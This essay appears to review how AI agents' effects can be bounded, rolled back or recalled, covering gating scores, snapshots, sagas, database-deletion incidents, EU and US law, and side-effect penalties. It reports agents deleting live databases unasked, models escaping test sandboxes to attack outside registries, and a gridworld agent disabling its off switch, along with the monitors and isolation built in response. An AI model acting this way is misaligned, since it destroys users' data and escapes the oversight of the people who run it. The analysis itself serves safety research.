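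However, reversibility is most useful when the damage estimate is wrong, and the formula gives it little weight whenever the estimate is low. Suppose the simulation estimates the restart's blast radius at a tenth of the maximum, but the true figure is six-tenths. The correct score would have been 0.46, which is high enough to require review, but the restart has already happened. The same mistake about a configuration change would matter less, because an operator could probably change it back. Muruaga's blast-radius score avoids this problem by adding irreversibility instead of multiplying by it, so a permanent action keeps a substantial score even when its reach is narrow.

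The score also depends on what else the model proposes. A restart with a blast radius of 0.3 scores 0.1 if no other candidate has a larger one. If the model also proposes a repair with a blast radius of 3, the same restart scores 0.91 and runs without review. An absolute scale would prevent this. GuardedAct has one, which labels each repair's risk as low, medium or high by comparison with 50 past incidents, but the gate's formula doesn't use the label. The formula also lets every configuration change run automatically, because r is 0.9 for these changes, which makes the score at least 0.9.

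An agent with a wider range of actions would need a different measure of damage. Sending a confidential file to a stranger doesn't slow any service down, so its blast radius would be 0 and its rollback confidence would be 1, regardless of its reversibility. GuardedAct avoids this problem because it allows only five types of repair, none of which sends messages.

Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials on a test application, with five kinds of fault.

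| | Model acts directly | Model limited to five types of repair | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services that the repair degraded | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Rollback succeeded when a repair failed | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Repairs sent to a human | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Much of the improvement came from limiting the model to five types of repair, before any simulation or gate was applied. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the rate of harm from 12% to less than 2%, but it also lowered the recovery rate from 94% to 65% and sent 80% of repairs to a human. Recovery with GuardedAct took about a minute on average. This leaves little time for anyone to review a repair, so the results may understate how much asking a human delays recovery. Cai and colleagues tested only one application, and they acknowledge that a repair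 aimed at the wrong service can still run automatically if it looks harmless in the simulation.

### Snapshots and rollback

An operator can make some actions reversible by saving the earlier state first. *Parallax* includes a component called Chronicle that saves the full contents before an agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration. Chronicle stores this copy where the agent can't alter it, with a record of the action that prompted the save. A user who later discovers a mistake can restore the saved version with a rollback command. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, so an agent that changes 150 files in an afternoon could exceed the limit before anyone checks its work.

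Joel Fokou, who designed Parallax, states as a principle that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible. The principle doesn't cover sent emails or calls to outside services, so he recommends human approval for irreversible actions of that kind.

Even within the system, the principle depends on recognizing a destructive action in time to save a copy. Parallax checks the command that starts a script but not what the script does, so a script could presumably delete files that Chronicle had not saved. Fokou's evaluation measured how many of 280 simulated attacks the system blocked, but it did not test whether rollback restored anything.

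Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery and found that a rollback can destroy other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the original file removed the agent's edit but also erased the later change, in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

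The same thing happened in a database when an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also removed the other person's row. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the rollback would have passed a test that only compared the two states.

Some undo commands restored less than expected. In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of a merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

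The researchers chose these cases to check particular claims about recovery, and they used made-up files and made changes one at a time. The tests therefore show that undoing can fail in ordinary software, but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

### Undoing a command and undoing its consequences

A rollback can restore what an agent changed without undoing the consequences. If an agent edits a program and an automated process publishes the new version, reverting the file does not uninstall that version for customers who already have it. Canceling a data transfer halfway through does not remove what the recipient has already copied. Removing Claude's malicious package from the public registry did not help the systems that had already run it. Shi and DiFranzo likewise note that a rollback can restore a code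 repository while a message the agent sent remains public.

Restoring the agent itself can create new effects. If an agent pays an invoice and then crashes, an operator might restart it from a checkpoint saved before the payment. The restored agent has no record of paying, so it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recovery systems, including ACRFence, which logs irreversible effects and checks the log when it restores an agent. ACRFence can protect only against repeats of effects that someone has identified as irreversible.

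When nobody can restore the earlier state, software may still be able to compensate for an action. A common method is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating step. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

Suppose an agent reserves a hall, charges a customer's card and emails the guests, then finds that the caterer is unavailable. It can release the hall and refund the card. But it can't take back the emails, so it has to send a correction, which some guests may not read.

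Planarian, another system in the review, combines the two methods by saving local files and recording compensating actions for changes elsewhere. Compensation works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last group. Compensation is harder when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's change may affect work that another has since built on it.

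Recovery gets little attention in the literature on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed described any way to roll back. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents, of which two clearly described recovery and 40 clearly described how agents gain access to tools. Companies may have recovery systems that they don't publish, so these figures don't show how often operators can undo an agent's actions in practice.

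### When agents deleted live data

Deleting data is generally easier to undo than leaking it. One surviving copy is enough to restore a deleted file, while containing a leak means removing every copy that outsiders hold.

In several recent cases, people recovered data that an agent had deleted because a copy survived outside the agent's reach. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Alexey Grigorev let a coding agent make changes to his computer systems, and after a setup mistake it erased the live system instead of duplicates. Fortune (2026) reports that he restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support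 staff.

Backups don't always restore everything an agent destroys. In July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups restored only part of the data.

The best-documented case is the nine-second deletion in Wang and colleagues' collection, in which an AI coding agent erased the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the deletion also removed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage. The cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data. Within days it had restored the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

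In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of how an agent deleted a customer's database. Nobody had told it to; it was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used a different route, where deletion was immediate. This made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway also kept separate off-site copies for disasters.

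In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, this deletion was R3 because PocketOS needed Railway's help to recover. Restoring the data did not undo the outage or give back the time the rental companies had lost.

Good Morning America reported that Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, called for destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to every route and also delayed the deletion of backups. A customer can now undo the same mistake without Railway's help, which brings the deletion closer to R1 even if the agent is no more accurate. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. A company will notice within minutes that its live database is missing, but it might not notice the loss of an old archive for months.

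## Do civilian AI rules require that effects can be stopped or recalled?

Railway added its 48-hour delay voluntarily after an accident. AI laws in the European Union and the United States rarely require that anyone be able to undo what a system has already done. They do require some developers to make systems accurate, give people a way to stop them, take faulty ones off the market, or report serious incidents.

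### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. It covers accuracy, stopping and recall in separate articles.

| Article | Duty | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life | Mainly accuracy |
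| 14 | People overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Stopping, and reversal of outputs |
| 20 | A provider whose system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Recall of the system |

The stop procedure in Article 14 must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is stricter than cutting the power, but it applies to the system, not to the effects of its earlier actions. The power to reverse an output is similarly limited. If a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, a manager can change the decision, but the company may already have given the job to someone else.

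Article 15 also briefly addresses bounding. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, and the Act's preamble mentions systems that interrupt themselves when they operate outside predetermined boundaries. Providers can choose other methods instead.

None of the three articles applies yet. A 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed the sections that contain them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to most high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

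Even then, the articles will not cover most of the agents in the incidents described so far. The European Commission's help service for the Act explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to include agents, although agents are not a separate legal category. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but one that writes code or manages email generally would not, even if its effects are permanent.

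### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

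None of these duties specifically requires a stop button or reversible effects. A provider might need either one to reduce a particular risk, but the Act leaves the choice of method largely open. The definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, but this helps determine what a company must report and doesn't limit what its models may do.

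The Commission's AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit calls market restriction one of the AI Act's strongest tools, but says a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests that regulators spell out the measures they might require, and his example would limit a model's effects by cutting off its internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problem.

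Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission asked providers in its first requests for information whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. This suggests that the Commission sees isolation as part of managing systemic risk, though asking the question does not make isolation a legal standard.

### Does the research exemption cover the 2026 tests?

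The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before its release. The model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, and OpenAI was testing it at the time. Read literally, the Act does not cover the attack. MLex (2026) reports that some lawmakers and legal experts doubt the law covers such cases and have asked whether it should be updated.

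The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares that providers' duties to manage systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It has also said that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry. That position makes sense only if the Act can apply to testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

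Another argument for coverage is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes, and the 2026 agents acted on real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a company trying out a hiring tool on real applicants better than a hacking exercise that the testers believed was sealed.

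Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing something on the market or putting it into service. This makes recall difficult, because a company cannot take a model off the market if it was never placed on it. He also notes that under EU product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If an agent escaped, a court might have to decide whether that argument is enough or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

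The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it. But the wording of the exemption supports the companies, at least for models they never released. It supports them less for tests of a model already on the market, because those tests no longer come before release.

The European Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

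### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 is therefore clearer than the EU Act about models that a developer never releases.

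Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the 2026 tests caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it occurred in a test designed to elicit it.

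New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect in January 2027. Neither New York nor California requires developers to be able to shut a model down or reverse what it has done. But a California developer that promises isolated test environments in its framework has to keep that promise, so a voluntary commitment to containment can become enforceable.

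An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown." This requirement covered only training and the models and modified versions that the developer controlled, so it excluded copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

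No general federal law requires AI developers to be able to stop or recall a system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a Department of Energy program to test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control, and would bar developers from deploying systems that have not gone through it. State AI laws may not last in their current form, because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge those that conflict with federal policy.

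### Recalling a product and recalling its effects

U.S. federal law requires recalls of some products that contain AI. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars a software update, so owners did not have to return them. The update changed how the cars behaved from then on but could not undo earlier crashes.

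The EU's definition of recall likewise concerns only the AI system itself. It covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to its provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it, so a measure can qualify even if some copies stay in use.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to requiring that effects can be recalled. If an organization has made someone's personal data public and has to erase it, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants their copies erased. A company whose AI agent published a customer list could face this duty, but the request may never reach someone who downloaded the list anonymously.

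Even recalling the product can fail if a model's weights have been openly released. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which was useful because the model was not public. If other people had downloaded the weights, deleting OpenAI's copy and closing the download page would not have affected their copies.

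When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or revoke access later. Before the release, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst an attacker could do. This is a sensible substitute for recall, but the estimate has to hold for as long as people keep copies, and somebody may later find a better way to draw dangerous abilities out of the same weights.

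The International AI Safety Report 2026, by an international group of experts, says that open weights help researchers and businesses, especially those with fewer resources, but warns that nobody can recall them and that their safeguards are easier to remove. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models partly because organizations with sensitive data can run them without sending the data to an outside company. Because nobody can recall the weights, a scientist can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and a hospital need not worry that its supplier will retire a model it depends on.

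Defenders of open release also argue that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what people can already do. This argument is strong when more capable models are already available to download, but much less convincing for the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, because the release can't be undone if the risk was misjudged. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that open models would soon match the capabilities of those in the Hugging Face attack. If so, keeping one model closed would delay access to those capabilities for only a limited time, though defenders could use that time to fix weaknesses.

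The EU AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore ask a provider to recall an open model, though a recall could only end official distribution and slow new downloads.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI announced changes to their tests well before any regulator ruled on the incidents. Most of the changes limit what agents can reach or stop agents sooner.

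Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It reviewed recent internal tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system.

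It asked outside testers to follow similar practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real test.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, since agents facing impossible tasks are more likely to look for a way around the limits.
- Write limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
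- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the agent goes out of scope.

The checks on tasks and instructions mainly improve accuracy, while the others bound the agent's reach or stop it.

OpenAI is building network controls so that one compromised component is not enough to reach the internet. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. A 30-minute limit would have helped with an attack that lasted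 days, but it would have been too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. OpenAI says it eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe cases.

In a separate statement about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it approves internet access, sets stop conditions and notifies those affected.

AISI staff must now justify internet access each time they allow it in a hacking exercise. The institute is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It wants test designers to assume that a capable model may exceed its task and to limit in advance how far it could go, though this may make tests less realistic.

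### Which rules demand containable effects?

Article 60 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring containability as such. It lets providers test certain high-risk systems on real people before release, under conditions that apply however accurate the system is. The system's predictions, recommendations and decisions must be ones that "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". A trial can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. After a serious incident, the provider must suspend or end the trial if it cannot immediately reduce the harm. The provider must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system.

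Article 60 would not have covered the 2026 hacking tests, because it applies to systems with high-risk uses such as hiring. It also covers only a system's decisions, not their consequences. Elsewhere, the Act lists reversibility among the factors the Commission must consider before adding new uses to the high-risk category. This factor can affect which systems face the rules, but it does not require a system's effects to be reversible.

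None of these EU or US laws specifically requires that a general-purpose agent's effects be bounded in advance or recallable afterwards. An agent that accurately publishes a file could comply with all of them even if nobody can get the file back.

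## Is containability really a separate requirement?

If containability is only part of acting correctly, the gap in these laws matters less, because a good enough standard of accuracy would eventually close it. Supporters of a separate requirement can point to errors that tests miss, steps that seem harmless but lead to harm, effects on people outside the task, and the need to learn from mistakes. Skeptics reply that an accurate agent would already account for all of this, or that the requirement would forbid too much.

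### Errors that tests miss

Developers measure accuracy in tests, but agents later meet situations that the tests did not include. Tests can also miss rare errors in familiar situations. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would make about 3,000 errors in a million tasks. A bound on the agent's effects limits the damage from all of these errors, including kinds that nobody thought to test for.

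Tests that check only whether an agent achieved the user's goal can also miss unauthorized changes the agent makes during the test. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It checked whether each agent did the job and, separately, whether it changed anything the user had not authorized. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might do so but also add a comment to an internal ticket. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. That figure is inflated by ambiguous tasks, where the agent was supposed to ask a question first and every run automatically counted as achieving the goal. On the other tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

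The benchmark caught these errors, so a skeptic can argue that the remedy is a better accuracy test. But each improvement covers only the errors somebody has thought of. Bounds have a similar weakness, since an administrator can misconfigure a sandbox or underestimate how dangerous a resource is. They are still easier to check, because a list of the addresses an agent can reach is much shorter than a list of everything it might do. This is a good argument for containability as a backup, but it weakens as agents become more accurate.

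### Harmless steps, harmful result

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone. Suppose one agent can read salary records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records. Together they can leak the salaries, although checking each agent separately would reveal nothing wrong. The theorem does not show how common such combinations are.

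*SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives some idea of how often single agents run into this problem. On average across the models tested, a sequence of individually plausible actions caused harm in 21.0% of runs, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% by model. Harm spread beyond the immediate target in 8.9% of runs. Benchmark tasks are not a random sample of ordinary work, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents cause such harm in practice.

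For a single agent, harm of this kind is still a failure of accuracy. In the *SEAM* (2026) tasks, every page is harmless by itself, but a careful person who read them all would realize that the final step harms the user. For example, one page might mention the user's nut allergy and another might list nuts among a cake's ingredients. An agent that orders the cake has made a mistake, even if each click was reasonable. Developers can address this by judging the whole sequence instead of each step.

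The argument is stronger when no agent can see the combined effect of all the agents' actions. In the simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each agent placed an acceptable order, but together the orders exceeded the company's limit. More accurate agents would not have helped unless each knew what the other 49 were doing. The shared budget solved the problem without requiring agents to know this.

### People outside the task

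An agent's user chooses the task, but it may affect other people who haven't agreed to those effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 7.6% of all runs included an unauthorized change that reached someone outside the user's workspace. The benchmark measured whether the user had authorized the change and did not measure whether the person outside the workspace objected to it.

However, whether people consented to an effect is a poor guide to whether it can be contained. Patching a stranger's computer without permission, as the Welchia worm did, is wrong even if the owner can reverse the patch. Newsletter subscribers, on the other hand, have agreed to receive emails that nobody can recall. People also affect one another all the time without needing consent, as when a shop cuts its prices without asking its competitors.

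A narrower argument avoids this problem. Accuracy depends on what the user meant, so an agent can be perfectly accurate and still harm people the user doesn't care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding "negative externalities", meaning harms to other people, and adds that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Unlike the argument from untested errors, this one remains just as strong if agents become more accurate. It supports a duty to limit harm to outsiders, and containing effects is one way to do that.

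### Mistakes people can learn from

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats agent design as a repeated process in which designers set a goal, watch what happens and correct the goal. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting its goal does not restore the equipment. After a reversible mistake, the designers can still use what they have learned.

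People also learn from irreversible mistakes, as when investigators study plane crashes and later flights become safer. Reversibility reduces the harm done in learning the lesson and lets the people who suffered the mistake benefit from that lesson. But someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be reversed. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident only in August, and by then an organization might have deleted the backups it needed to reverse the damage.

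### Is containability just accuracy, properly specified?

The most serious objection is that a fully accurate agent would already consider where its effects go. By the reasoning of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, if an agent breaks a vase while crossing a room, its designer left something out of the goal. If the goal were complete, a separate containability requirement would be unnecessary.

Researchers have tried to write the missing part of the goal in a general form, so that designers don't have to list every vase. One well-known attempt is relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It measures how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach:

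d = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

N is the number of possible states. For each state s, R₀(s) is how easily the agent could reach it after doing nothing, and R₁(s) is how easily it can reach it after acting, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β × d, where the designer chooses β.

Suppose a box blocks an agent's way in a world with ten states, all of which the agent could still reach after doing nothing. Pushing the box into a corner, where it will be stuck, leaves four states reachable, so d is 0.6. Pushing it sideways leaves nine, so d is 0.1. The corner route is quicker and earns 45 points, while the sideways route earns 43. If β is 10, the corner route scores 45 − 6 = 39 and the sideways route scores 43 − 1 = 42, so the agent pushes the box sideways. If β is below 4, the agent pushes the box into the corner. If β is above 430, the agent does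 best by not moving.

In tests on small grid worlds, agents with this penalty took the safe route around a similar box. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the comparison state, failed because it was the same for both routes. Other results depended on what the agent compared the world with. An agent that compared it with the starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When agents compared it with how the world would have been if they had never acted, some versions rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

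*Conservative Agency* introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalizes actions that greatly change the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals, rather than changes in which states it can reach. An agent using this method with a perfect model of its world passed all five tests. An agent using a version of relative reachability passed three, and in one of the two it failed, it disabled its own off switch. The researchers thought relative reachability would pass all five if it shared their method's other design choices.

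*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in a game with billions of states. On one task, the agent avoided 61% of an ordinary agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. On another task, it avoided only 25% of the side effects, and on a third task it avoided 37% but earned less reward. With a large enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

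These penalties also apply to large changes whether or not they are harmful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. They add that the useful range for the penalty can be very small, so a designer who lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

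The same limitation appears when an agent publishes a file. Relative reachability penalizes any release that strangers can copy, valuable or not, so someone still has to decide how much each release is worth.

Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects rather than trained them to avoid side effects, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tried a penalty in a setting where agents could do one another favors that might harm an absent team. Among the risky favors agents granted, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favors instead of 77.5%.

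### Do accurate agents notice what they cannot undo?

The objection concerns an ideal agent, and existing agents often complete tasks well without considering what their actions rule out. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a small change in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. The models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should not, and success on one half of a pair did not predict success on the other.

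The models were no more careful with tasks that involved changing something than with requests for information. In one case, seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. These models date from early 2026 or earlier. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than their predecessors, but in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, models became worse at holding back as they became better at acting.

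*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested more recent models in an artificial game about time travel. The agent can go back and change the past, except for anything it has already seen in a record. If it looks at a photograph showing that someone left a dragon costume's head behind, it can no longer go back and load the head onto the van. Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, played almost perfectly when reading records did not limit what they could change. When it did, they read a record they should have left alone in 28%, 39% and 56% of games, respectively.

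The models had understood the rule. After reading the wrong record, they almost always gave up on the blocked change or predicted that it would fail. A note beside every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, reduced the three models' mistake rates to 3%, 6% and 1%. A fourth model, DeepSeek Flash, rarely made these mistakes even without the notes.

The skeptic is right in principle that an agent that foresaw every consequence and weighed everyone's interests correctly would not need a second requirement. In practice, better task performance has not reliably made agents better at noticing which options they are giving up, while an explicit reminder helped them do so in Zhang's game. Containability is also easier to test. To check whether an agent can reach the internet, an engineer does not first have to decide what a perfectly specified goal would be.

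### The value of waiting

Someone who acts irreversibly loses the chance to use what they learn later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who were studying decisions to build on natural land, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should count this loss against acting now.

Suppose a company can have its agent publish a dataset this month or next month. The data have a 30% chance of containing a serious privacy problem, and the company will find out in a month whether they do. Publishing early earns an extra $20,000. After the first month, published data are worth $100,000 if they are sound and cost the company $150,000 if they are not. We assume for simplicity that the problem does no harm in the first month.

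| Choice | Expected value, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 45 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 |
| Wait, then publish only if the data are sound | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| Publish now and recall the data if they are not sound | 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 90 |

If the company ignores what it will learn by waiting, it values waiting at $25,000 and publishing now at $45,000, so it publishes. Counting what it will learn raises the value of waiting by $45,000, to $70,000, so it waits. Economists call this increase the option value. If the company could recall the data completely, it would do best to publish at once, for $90,000. That is $20,000 more than waiting is worth, so recall would be worth $20,000 to the company.

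*Metis AI* (2026), drawing on later work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, argues that AI systems that maximize expected value will systematically undervalue keeping options open, because they treat each decision as a one-time calculation. The example suggests only that an agent will undervalue its options if its designers leave later decisions out of the calculation, which is a problem of specification, as the skeptic would say. Every figure in the table is an ordinary expected value, and waiting beats publishing once the calculation includes next month's decision.

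### Acts that ought to spread

Another objection is that many valuable acts have effects that cannot be recalled. A scientist who publishes a finding wants others to keep and use it. A health agency that warns of unsafe tap water wants the warning to spread as far as possible. A strict requirement that effects be recallable would forbid both.

Option value should be weighed against the benefits of acting now, so it doesn't justify such a ban. In the dataset example, publishing immediately would be better if the first month were worth more than $45,000 instead of $20,000. It would also be better if the company had nothing to learn by waiting, because a delay would only lose it the $20,000. Issuing a water warning immediately would easily pass a similar test, because most of the warning's value comes from being early.

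Waiting can have permanent effects too, since people who drink the water in the meantime cannot undo having drunk it. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about side-effect penalties that treat doing nothing as safe. An agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it suddenly does nothing.

This objection defeats a requirement that every effect be containable, but not a weaker requirement that somebody justify any uncontainable effect before the agent causes it.

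### Does containment encourage carelessness?

A developer who trusts the sandbox may be less careful about how the agent behaves inside it. The 2026 incidents partly fit this worry, because Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of its test environments. But the testers had deliberately switched off the usual filters, so the incidents are weak evidence that isolation made anyone careless about training.

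Easy recovery could have the same effect. A company that can restore a deleted database in minutes may never find out why its agent keeps deleting it. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility should not replace limits based on severity or permission, because even a change that people can compensate for may do serious harm first.

The danger is greatest if a company combines behavior and containment in one score, since a good sandbox can then make up for a badly behaved agent. Separate tests, each with its own pass mark, would prevent this, though a company could still put more effort into whichever test is easier to pass.

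### How far does the law of war carry over?

The law of war is the clearest precedent for assessing aim and effects separately, but it governs attacks, which are intended to do harm, while an agent's user usually intends none. A commander weighs harm to civilians against a military advantage, whereas a company would be weighing harm to strangers against its own convenience or profit, which is a reason to limit civilian agents more strictly. But most of what agents do is trivial compared with a bombing, and harms as minor as an unwanted email don't call for a rule designed for contagious diseases.

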